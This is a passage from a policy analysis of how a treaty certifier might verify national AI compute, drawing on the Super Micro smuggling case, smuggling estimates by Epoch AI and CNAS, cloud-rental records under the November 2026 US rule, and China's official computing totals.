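In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. It is the largest alleged case of AI chip smuggling so far. Licence files would not have helped a certifier with this case, because companies could generally ship AI servers to Thailand without a US licence until November 2026.

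In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the servers often went from the US to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer, and from there to China without the licence that US rules required. They value the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more. They haven't published a total for the whole period, but Epoch AI quotes a passage alleging that most of the servers went to China.

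Only one defendant has admitted guilt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former manager in its Taiwan office, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

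Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. They also named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denies business ties with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON.

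### Real sales and false users

The alleged falsehoods concerned the servers' location and who would use them, so Super Micro's sales records may have been largely correct. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer accounted for one in every 20 dollars the company earned from 2024 to 2025.

| Record | What it indicated | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's sales records | The buyer had bought $2.5 billion of servers | None, since prosecutors agree that the sales took place |
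| End-user documents | The buyer would use the servers itself | Messages about delivery locations in China; the buyer's lack of space |
| Evidence for inspectors | The servers were still in the buyer's warehouse | Surveillance footage from the warehouse |

Most of the evidence contradicting the papers came from a criminal investigation. A treaty certifier would have no power to read private messages or seize camera footage, but before the servers left the factory it could ask how much data-centre space the buyer had.

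The Super Micro case suggests that a country could defeat a treaty's spot checks by showing inspectors substitute servers. Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department scheduled its own check for that December, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the machines awaiting inspectors were substitutes for the ones Super Micro had sold, which were already in China. Under Baker's proposal, inspectors would pick chip identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. They would also need to watch the chips run a calculation that only working chips of that model could finish in time.

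Accounts of the route differ. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says the servers went directly to China. If that were right, Thailand's customs office would have had no imports to record, and comparing its records with Super Micro's delivery papers could have exposed the diversion. Prosecutors say the servers reached the buyer in Southeast Asia first, in which case the import records could have matched the papers.

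### The power the servers would have needed

US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the data-centre capacity for so many servers. Engadget gives a figure of 100 megawatts, apparently the power the servers would have needed.

A certifier could have reached a similar figure from public information. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, the 80,000 or so chips that Epoch AI counts in the case would have needed:

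80,000 chips × 1,472 watts ≈ 118 megawatts

This figure is probably too low, because about half of the chips were B200s. Nvidia rates a B200 at up to 1,000 watts and an H100 at up to 700. If the rest of the data centre's power use rises in proportion, each B200 needs about 2,100 watts and the total comes to 143 megawatts. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks of 2025 would alone have needed at least 24 megawatts.

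Nobody has published OBON's actual capacity, but Engadget reports that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. If "a few hundred" means 300, OBON would have needed 39–48% of the national total. A project of that size would have been hard to miss, and Thailand's electricity companies would have known about it years in advance.

Nvidia rejects this criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", and that owning servers helps a young company raise money and secure data-centre space. This is a reasonable defence of a single order, since a company may well buy servers before its building is ready, but a weaker one of two years of orders worth $2.5 billion. Servers lose value quickly, so a company with nowhere to plug them in has good reason to stop buying.

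A lack of power would show only that the chips were not running at the buyer's sites. They might be in storage rather than diverted. The certifier could list them as delivered but not installed, and ask to see them if the buyer still had no power contract several months later. It should get the capacity figure from the electricity company, because a buyer that lies about its customers may also lie about how much power its sites have.

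The check can detect only large mismatches. Power use per chip varies so much between sites that a buyer with 90 megawatts could plausibly claim to be running all 80,000 chips. A real cloud company that installed three quarters of its chips and sold the rest to China would probably pass.

Nvidia also told Fortune that it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The lack of support may put off some buyers.

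### One set of chips in two stock balances

The diverted servers would make Thailand's expected stock too high and China's too low by the same amount, so comparing worldwide totals would not reveal either error.

Suppose Thailand has 120,000 H100e from other purchases and all of the buyer's servers entered the country. Epoch AI estimates those servers at about 141,000 H100e, so the certifier would expect a stock of about 261,000, just over the 250,000 tier threshold in the earlier example. The true stock depends on how many of the servers then left the country.

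| Value of servers diverted | H100e diverted | Thailand's expected stock | Thailand's true stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million | 29,000 | 261,000 | 232,000 |
| $1.25 billion | 70,500 | 261,000 | 190,500 |
| $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 261,000 | 120,000 |

In all three cases Thailand belongs in the lower tier, but the certifier would put it in the upper one. If the Thai government honestly declared 120,000, it would appear to be hiding 141,000. It would then have to prove that the chips were not in the country, which is difficult for a government that never knew they had arrived. Electricity records could also help by showing that no site in Thailand was using enough power to run them.

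If China's declaration left out the smuggled chips, it would agree with the supplier records, and the certifier might treat this as confirmation. The omission could be unintentional. If the government compiled its total by surveying companies, and those companies denied having banned chips, an honest ministry would report too low a figure. A full declaration would exceed the supplier records and give US investigators evidence of smuggling. To get accurate figures, a treaty might have to bar the use of declarations to enforce export controls, and the US would be reluctant to agree.

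### Epoch AI's estimate of the whole trade

To correct China's balance, a certifier would need an estimate of smuggling from all sources. Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, the figure cited earlier, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based it on cases in which chips left lawful supply chains and on reports about the people selling such chips inside China.

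The first kind comes from indictments and investigative journalism. Epoch AI lists 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for half of that total. Another 39% is chips that may be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that says it complies with the rules. The estimate therefore depends heavily on two cases, neither of which had led to a conviction when the researchers published it.

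The model then makes two adjustments. It lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, and raises it because investigators miss many cases:

smuggled compute ≈ alleged diversion × share that reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with random values for each uncertain quantity. It assumes that between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators detect about 25% of all diversion. A rough version with the middle values goes as follows:

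- Super Micro: 141,000 × 75% ≈ 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% ≈ 56,000
- The ten other cases: about 30,000
- Total after the accuracy adjustment: 192,000 × 80% ≈ 154,000
- Total including undetected cases: 154,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that range. The rough total falls to about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of diversion and rises to 1.5 million if they detect 10%.

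The detection rate is also the assumption with the least direct evidence. The researchers chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which authorities detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, of which they detect a third. Smuggling may be easier to detect in retrospect, because catching a regular smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, but nobody knows how many regular smugglers remain uncaught.

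### Counting the sellers in China

The second kind of evidence does not require a detection rate for diversion. Chinese resellers need customers, so journalists can find and question them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100 stores, though reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports:

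chips smuggled = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each, and assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through them. For example, 75 sellers with 2,000 chips each would give a total of 150,000 ÷ 82%, or about 183,000 chips. The range for sales per seller is wide because a few big dealers may handle most of the trade. The Financial Times reported that one dealer sold $400 million of hardware in about three months of 2025, while many of the sellers in the Journal's report had only dozens of chips a month.

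This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two methods' results, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging raises the bottom of the range to 290,000, higher than either method gives separately. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are mostly independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence about sellers, though they are small, and both methods rely on some of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the published range.

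The estimate covers only hardware inside China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100e through lawful imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of the country's total at the bottom of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the top.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The report's model combines small purchases from resellers in third countries with larger purchases by cloud companies that send some of their chips on to China.

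Epoch AI compares the two estimates for 2024 and adds its own for 2025. The brackets contain 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's and CNAS's median estimates for 2024 differ by less than a quarter in number of chips but by more than half in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67%, with more of the older A100s. The mix matters even more in 2025, when the estimated number of chips rose by about two thirds but their computing power tripled, because smugglers had begun to bring in B200s.

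The agreement on the number of chips is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, including the number of sellers in 2024 and the range of sales for each. If those inputs are wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stated quantities implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips, so CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

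According to Engadget, US officials have since said they believe China has smuggled in at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, the number that planned data centres in western China could hold. That figure is compatible with both earlier estimates but too vague to narrow either.

### What customs officers and courts have found

Enforcement records cover only a tiny part of the estimated smuggling. The two Malaysian seizures in the customs section involved 102 servers worth about $25 million, or 1% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. At eight chips per server, they held about 800 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 were smuggled in 2025. The October 2026 seizure falls outside the period of that estimate, so the comparison doesn't give an interception rate. But 800 chips would be a tenth of a year's smuggling only if smuggling had fallen by 97% from its estimated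 2025 level.

American seizures have been larger but are still small compared with the estimate. U.S. authorities seized more than $50 million of chips in Operation Gatekeeper, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman caught in the same investigation, and his company pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, 0.4% of the 466,000 it estimates for the two years. A certifier who counted only smuggling proved in court would therefore leave almost all of the smuggled chips out of China's balance.

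Suppliers can stop more chips by refusing an order than customs officers have seized afterwards. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that a group ordered 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, and that 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, Gerut reports. The order was worth more than twice as much as the Malaysian and Gatekeeper seizures combined.

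The US has since moved in that direction. The November 2026 rule's licence requirement for Malaysia also covers Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Nvidia then told server makers, including Super Micro and Dell, to stop shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia can evidently control some deliveries made by other companies. A treaty could have Nvidia require server makers to obtain proof of a buyer's power supply before they ship a large order.

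CNAS proposes two further measures. Companies would have to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip left a country or changed owners, and chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The notices would do little if the people filing them were part of the scheme, but the location software would depend less on their honesty. If these proofs stopped for 80,000 chips in Thailand, the certifier could remove the chips from Thailand's confirmed stock and start looking for them, although some might only be broken or switched off.

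## Megaspeed and rented computing: records held by cloud providers

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to news reports that C4ADS cites. That money would have bought 184,000 H100s at $25,000 each, fewer than the 250,000 threshold in the earlier example. But the chips that Epoch AI thinks may be missing from Megaspeed's data centres were mostly B200s and cost about $34,000 each. At that price and mix, $4.6 billion would have bought about 135,000 chips with the computing power of 300,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more.

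Import records can show when these servers entered a country and which company imported them, but not whether Megaspeed switched them on or who used them. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. At the power figures used for the Super Micro case, that capacity would run 33,000 to 46,000 chips, so most of the 135,000 would have needed space elsewhere.

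Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. C4ADS traced a network of owners who "may have ties" to China, but this does not show that anyone in China controls the company. Its financial link to the Chinese company Alibaba is clearer. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes a 2024 loan from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as collateral. The Malaysian subsidiary had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba.

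This makes Alibaba a plausible customer of Megaspeed, but it doesn't show which chips Alibaba used or for how long. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, which could be true even if Alibaba rented thousands of them, because renting a chip in Malaysia doesn't move it to China.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore has its own. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that both investigations were still open in late November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

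On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The listing therefore doesn't give a certifier grounds to move Megaspeed's chips from one country's total to another's.

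### What a provider knows

Customs records of a server usually end when it reaches the data centre. If the owner rents it to a Malaysian bank in January and a Chinese AI developer in February, customs offices don't record the change because the server hasn't crossed a border.

The cloud provider does have a record, because it has to bill both customers. Its files will normally include each customer's legal name, the site where the customer's machines are, and the chip-hours it sold, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours. For large customers, the provider may also know the parent company. With these figures, a certifier could calculate how much compute each country's companies used:

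average compute used = chip-hours × H100e per chip ÷ hours in the period

A company that rents 10,000 B200s for 90 days to train a model uses 21.6 million chip-hours, or 54 million H100e-hours. That averages 25,000 H100e over the 90 days but only about 6,200 over a year. If a treaty used annual averages, a short, very large training run would look like the work of a small cluster, so the parties might prefer quarterly averages or the highest figure in the year. They would also have to decide whether to count chips that a customer reserves but leaves idle.

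Chip-hours also allow a check on the provider. A company with 10,000 chips can sell at most 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it reports selling 12 million, but the electricity meter shows that the site ran near full power throughout, somebody used most of the other 9.6 million. The provider may have used them for its own work or left a customer off the list.

The parent company is harder to identify. Apex has a Singapore address, so a certifier who went by billing addresses would assign its use to Singapore. BIS uses the parent's headquarters instead. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if the company is based elsewhere. A treaty that counted compute by use would need a similar rule, and providers would need ownership records to apply it.

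### One cluster, two declarations

Suppose a company from state B rents a cluster of 40,000 H100e in state A. Domestic companies use the rest of the compute in each state, which is 225,000 H100e in A and 215,000 H100e in B. The two states therefore have 480,000 H100e in total.

| Counting rule | State A (host) | State B (user) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count by territory | 265,000 | 215,000 | 480,000 |
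| Both count by use | 225,000 | 255,000 | 480,000 |
| A counts by territory, B by use | 265,000 | 255,000 | 520,000 |
| A counts by use, B by territory | 225,000 | 215,000 | 440,000 |
| Each counts half of the cluster | 245,000 | 235,000 | 480,000 |

With a threshold of 250,000 H100e, the cluster can put either state, both or neither in the upper tier, depending on how it is counted. Splitting it equally between them gives the right total but leaves both in the lower tier, even though A has 265,000 H100e in its data centres.

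A treaty could avoid double-counting in the world total by listing each cluster once, with its host, owner and user. The host could have a duty to admit inspectors, and the user a duty to give notice of large training runs. The certifier could also compare the two states' records, as it would with customs statistics. If B declared 40,000 H100e of rented compute in A, but A's providers had billed B's companies for 55,000, the certifier would know which providers to question about the missing 15,000.

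### The US rule of November 2026

The US has begun to require companies to collect some of this information. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule BIS released on 16 November, took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

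TPP stands for total processing performance. It is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100, in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The licence threshold is therefore about 0.3% of the 250,000 H100e tier threshold. Data centres that share workloads as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay below 760 chips by splitting a linked cluster across buildings.

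If a data centre starts renting more than this amount to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever has the chips needs a licence. Sites that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS will judge each application individually. The main exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, and exporters who use this exemption must report it.

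Chip suppliers have to ask how a data centre identifies its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must also warn the data centre that a later change of customers may require a licence. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has good reason to keep customer files.

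The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a separate part of the same rule. It also applies when chips change hands within these countries, whoever will use them. The exemption for US-owned buyers requires monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports could help show where American cloud companies keep their chips, which Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't show. The exemption doesn't cover rentals. An American company renting a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese customer still needs a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

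The rule also tightens the foundry controls that followed the Sophgo case. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip when the designer is in a country to which exporting such chips requires a licence. ChinaTalk says this closes a route by which foundries and packagers could clear Chinese designs themselves. According to Holland & Knight, designers with headquarters outside Taiwan and two specified groups of countries can't qualify as "authorized", so Israeli designers need individual approval from BIS. This helps a certifier because more foundry orders should produce a licence application naming the designer.

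### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through the cloud. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule without that legislation. If a court struck down the rental controls, data centres would have much less reason to collect the customer records.

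BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company with Chinese headquarters, and it now argues that this included chips in other countries that such a company would use remotely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale describes a narrower version, which applies only if the Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's compute. Under either version, a provider that gave a treaty certifier an honest list of its past customers might be admitting to a violation. Providers would therefore need the same protection from export-control enforcement as states that declare smuggled chips, or many would probably leave those customers off the list.

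### How much compute China rents

In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided about a fifth of China's AI compute, down from more than a third in its April estimate. ChinaTalk had built a new model of China's total compute between the two estimates, so the lower share doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. ChinaTalk puts the rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which would be a third of a 3.6 million total but a fifth of a 6 million total.

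The November article also puts rented chips at one third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. Their share is higher here because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk warns that all these numbers are illustrative.

The evidence for growth in renting comes from individual sites. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk found that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e from January to October 2026. It believes the tenants are probably Chinese. Nearly all the capacity Epoch AI tracks at such foreign sites is in three Johor data centres. A count by territory would assign that capacity to Malaysia, while a count by use would assign it to China if ChinaTalk is right about the tenants.

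DayOne runs two of those three data centres. It gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The revenue figure is reasonable evidence of who the main customer is, but it doesn't show what share of the chips that customer uses. If DayOne supplies only the building and the power, it may not know how many chips the customer has installed. The certifier would then need records from ByteDance or from whoever owns the servers.

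Rental contracts can also overstate use. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, then cancelled in early November after US officials raised concerns. A certifier who counted signed contracts would have credited China with chips that Tencent never used, just as one who counted export licences would have credited it with H200s that Nvidia never shipped. Counting chip-hours avoids this mistake because they build up only after the service begins.

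### Privacy, foreign providers and shell customers

Cloud customers have good reason to object to sharing these records, because daily chip-hours could reveal when an AI developer was training a large model and roughly how much compute it was using. Providers may also lack the right to share the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to obtain the details that the US rule requires about their customers' own customers.

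But a certifier could count compute by who uses it without seeing what anyone was computing. It would need only a quarterly total for each site, divided by the country of the customer's parent company. An auditor could check the customers' names in confidence, as with Nvidia's orders. The treaty could also exempt small customers, so that a university renting 64 chips for a month wouldn't have to identify itself.

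The US rule applies to anyone who has the chips, including a Malaysian or Thai company with no American owners. But its main threat is to restrict future exports, which matters little to a provider that doesn't plan to buy more American chips or already gets them from smugglers. It also matters less to a provider that uses only Huawei chips. BIS said in 2025 that using those chips "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it would struggle to enforce this inside China. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the US, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

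Host governments can require records from providers that the US can't reach. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help count compute by territory. To count it by use, Malaysia would also have to ask data centres who their customers are and how many chip-hours each one uses.

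Shell companies are the most serious problem for a count by use. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore with local directors and rent chips in its name, or hire an independent company to train a model on its behalf. The US rule covers both arrangements if the data centre's operator knows about them, and according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowledge" includes being aware that they are highly probable. But a provider that checks the company register and finds only Singaporean owners may have no reason to suspect anything. Payment records might reveal the connection if the money came from China. A loan like Apex's could also be a clue, though lenders finance many companies whose products they never use.

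A developer could also divide its rentals among several shell companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether BIS would combine the compute that separate restricted customers get from one data centre. If it didn't, 50 shell companies renting 700 H100s each could use 35,000 at a single site without any one company crossing the licence threshold.

A false customer name wouldn't change a count by territory, because the chips would still be in the same building. In a count by use, the certifier could assign chip-hours to the host state until the provider identified the customer's parent company. Malaysia would then have a reason to make its data centre operators find out who owns their customers, because every unidentified customer would raise Malaysia's total.

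## China's published computing total set against outside counts

China already publishes a national total for AI computing, so a certifier could try comparing that country's figure with outside counts today. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), announced that "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. Also in April, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the work the chips do. Neither the ministry nor ChinaTalk expected its figures to set a treaty tier.

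### Sixteen bits or eight

A chip performs more operations per second when the numbers it handles are shorter, so a total in EFLOPS means little without the number format. Zhang's announcement didn't include one. An H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, which gives two answers:

- 16-bit: 1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.90 million H100e
- 8-bit: 1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.95 million H100e

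The missing label makes a difference of 950,000 H100e, nearly four times the 250,000 threshold in the earlier example.

Other official figures point strongly to 16 bits. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives MIIT's total for June 2025, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) identifies it as a 16-bit (FP16) figure. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, also used FP16 for its December total, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). Xinhua (2026) used the same format for its June 2026 figure. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a higher figure for that month, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

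| Date | Announced or reported by | EFLOPS | Format given | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | FP16 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | None | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | Xinhua | 2,185 | FP16 | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | None | 2.43 million |

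If Zhang had used 8-bit rates, China's calculated capacity would have fallen by about 40% between December and March and then more than doubled by June. With 16-bit rates, it grew by 18% in one quarter and 16% in the next.

China has also used 32-bit figures. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which moves data processing to energy-rich western regions, aimed for a national capacity of 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic by 2025. Anyone who compared that target with 1,882 EFLOPS would wrongly conclude that China had reached six times its goal.

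Even with the format settled, the official total and the outside counts treat some chips differently. ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI in comparing chips by their 8-bit rates. For a chip that has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides the 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate. Such a chip with a 16-bit rate of 500 TFLOP/s would add 0.51 H100e to the converted official total but only 0.25 to an outside count. The difference could matter if China has many older or simpler chips.

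### What counts as intelligent computing

According to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, Chinese statistics divide computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing. Intelligent computing services use GPUs and NPUs (processors designed for neural networks). This excludes ordinary servers but sets no minimum speed or maximum age. In the announcement, Zhang also didn't specify whether the total includes smuggled or broken chips, or whether it uses the higher "sparse" rates that manufacturers advertise. If every operator had reported sparse rates, the true figure would again be about 0.95 million H100e.

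The two totals for June 2026 differ by 215 EFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100e, and probably come from separate series. The higher one is 50.9% above the end of 2025, which is consistent with the National Data Administration's total for that December. The lower one is 177% above June 2025, which is consistent with MIIT's total for that month. The agencies may survey different sites or use different definitions. A treaty would have to specify which agency's total counts as the declaration, because the gap between the two totals is almost as large as the example threshold.

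### ChinaTalk's count of the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies could have obtained by each route. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Route | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
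| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable of the four, because the sellers are public companies. The H20 accounts for nearly half of these imports, with 1.5 million chips that provide only 224,000 H100e of computing power. The A100s that China bought before the US restricted them in October 2022 are harder to estimate, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide.

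Remote access is the largest category and, according to ChinaTalk, the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates it from known foreign data centres, tender documents and an allowance for undiscovered sites. The total also doesn't account for chips that have burned out. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

MIIT's figure is for China's own infrastructure, so the comparable outside total leaves out remote access:

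460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000 ≈ 1.82 million H100e

The outside count is within 5% of the official March figure of 1.90 million. The match is less exact than it looks, because most of ChinaTalk's data on chip deliveries stop at the end of 2025. The official December figure, 1.61 million, is 11% below the count. Installation delays could explain that gap.

Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate, a median of 660,000 H100e, would raise the count to 2.02 million. Without any smuggled chips, the count would be 1.36 million. The official December total lies between these two figures, so the comparison can't show whether China's statistics include smuggled chips.

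Epoch AI's work implies a similar total of about 2 million, but this adds little confirmation because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei largely from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's main addition is about 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chip designers, which Epoch AI doesn't track.

### Estimating from the workload

Nick Corvino wrote the second estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, and didn't compare results with his colleague until both had finished. He started with the computing that China's AI services need:

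- Running finished models takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this requires 431,000.
- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works for four months at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, so this requires 128,000.
- Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Only about 20% of China's total stock is in use at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million.

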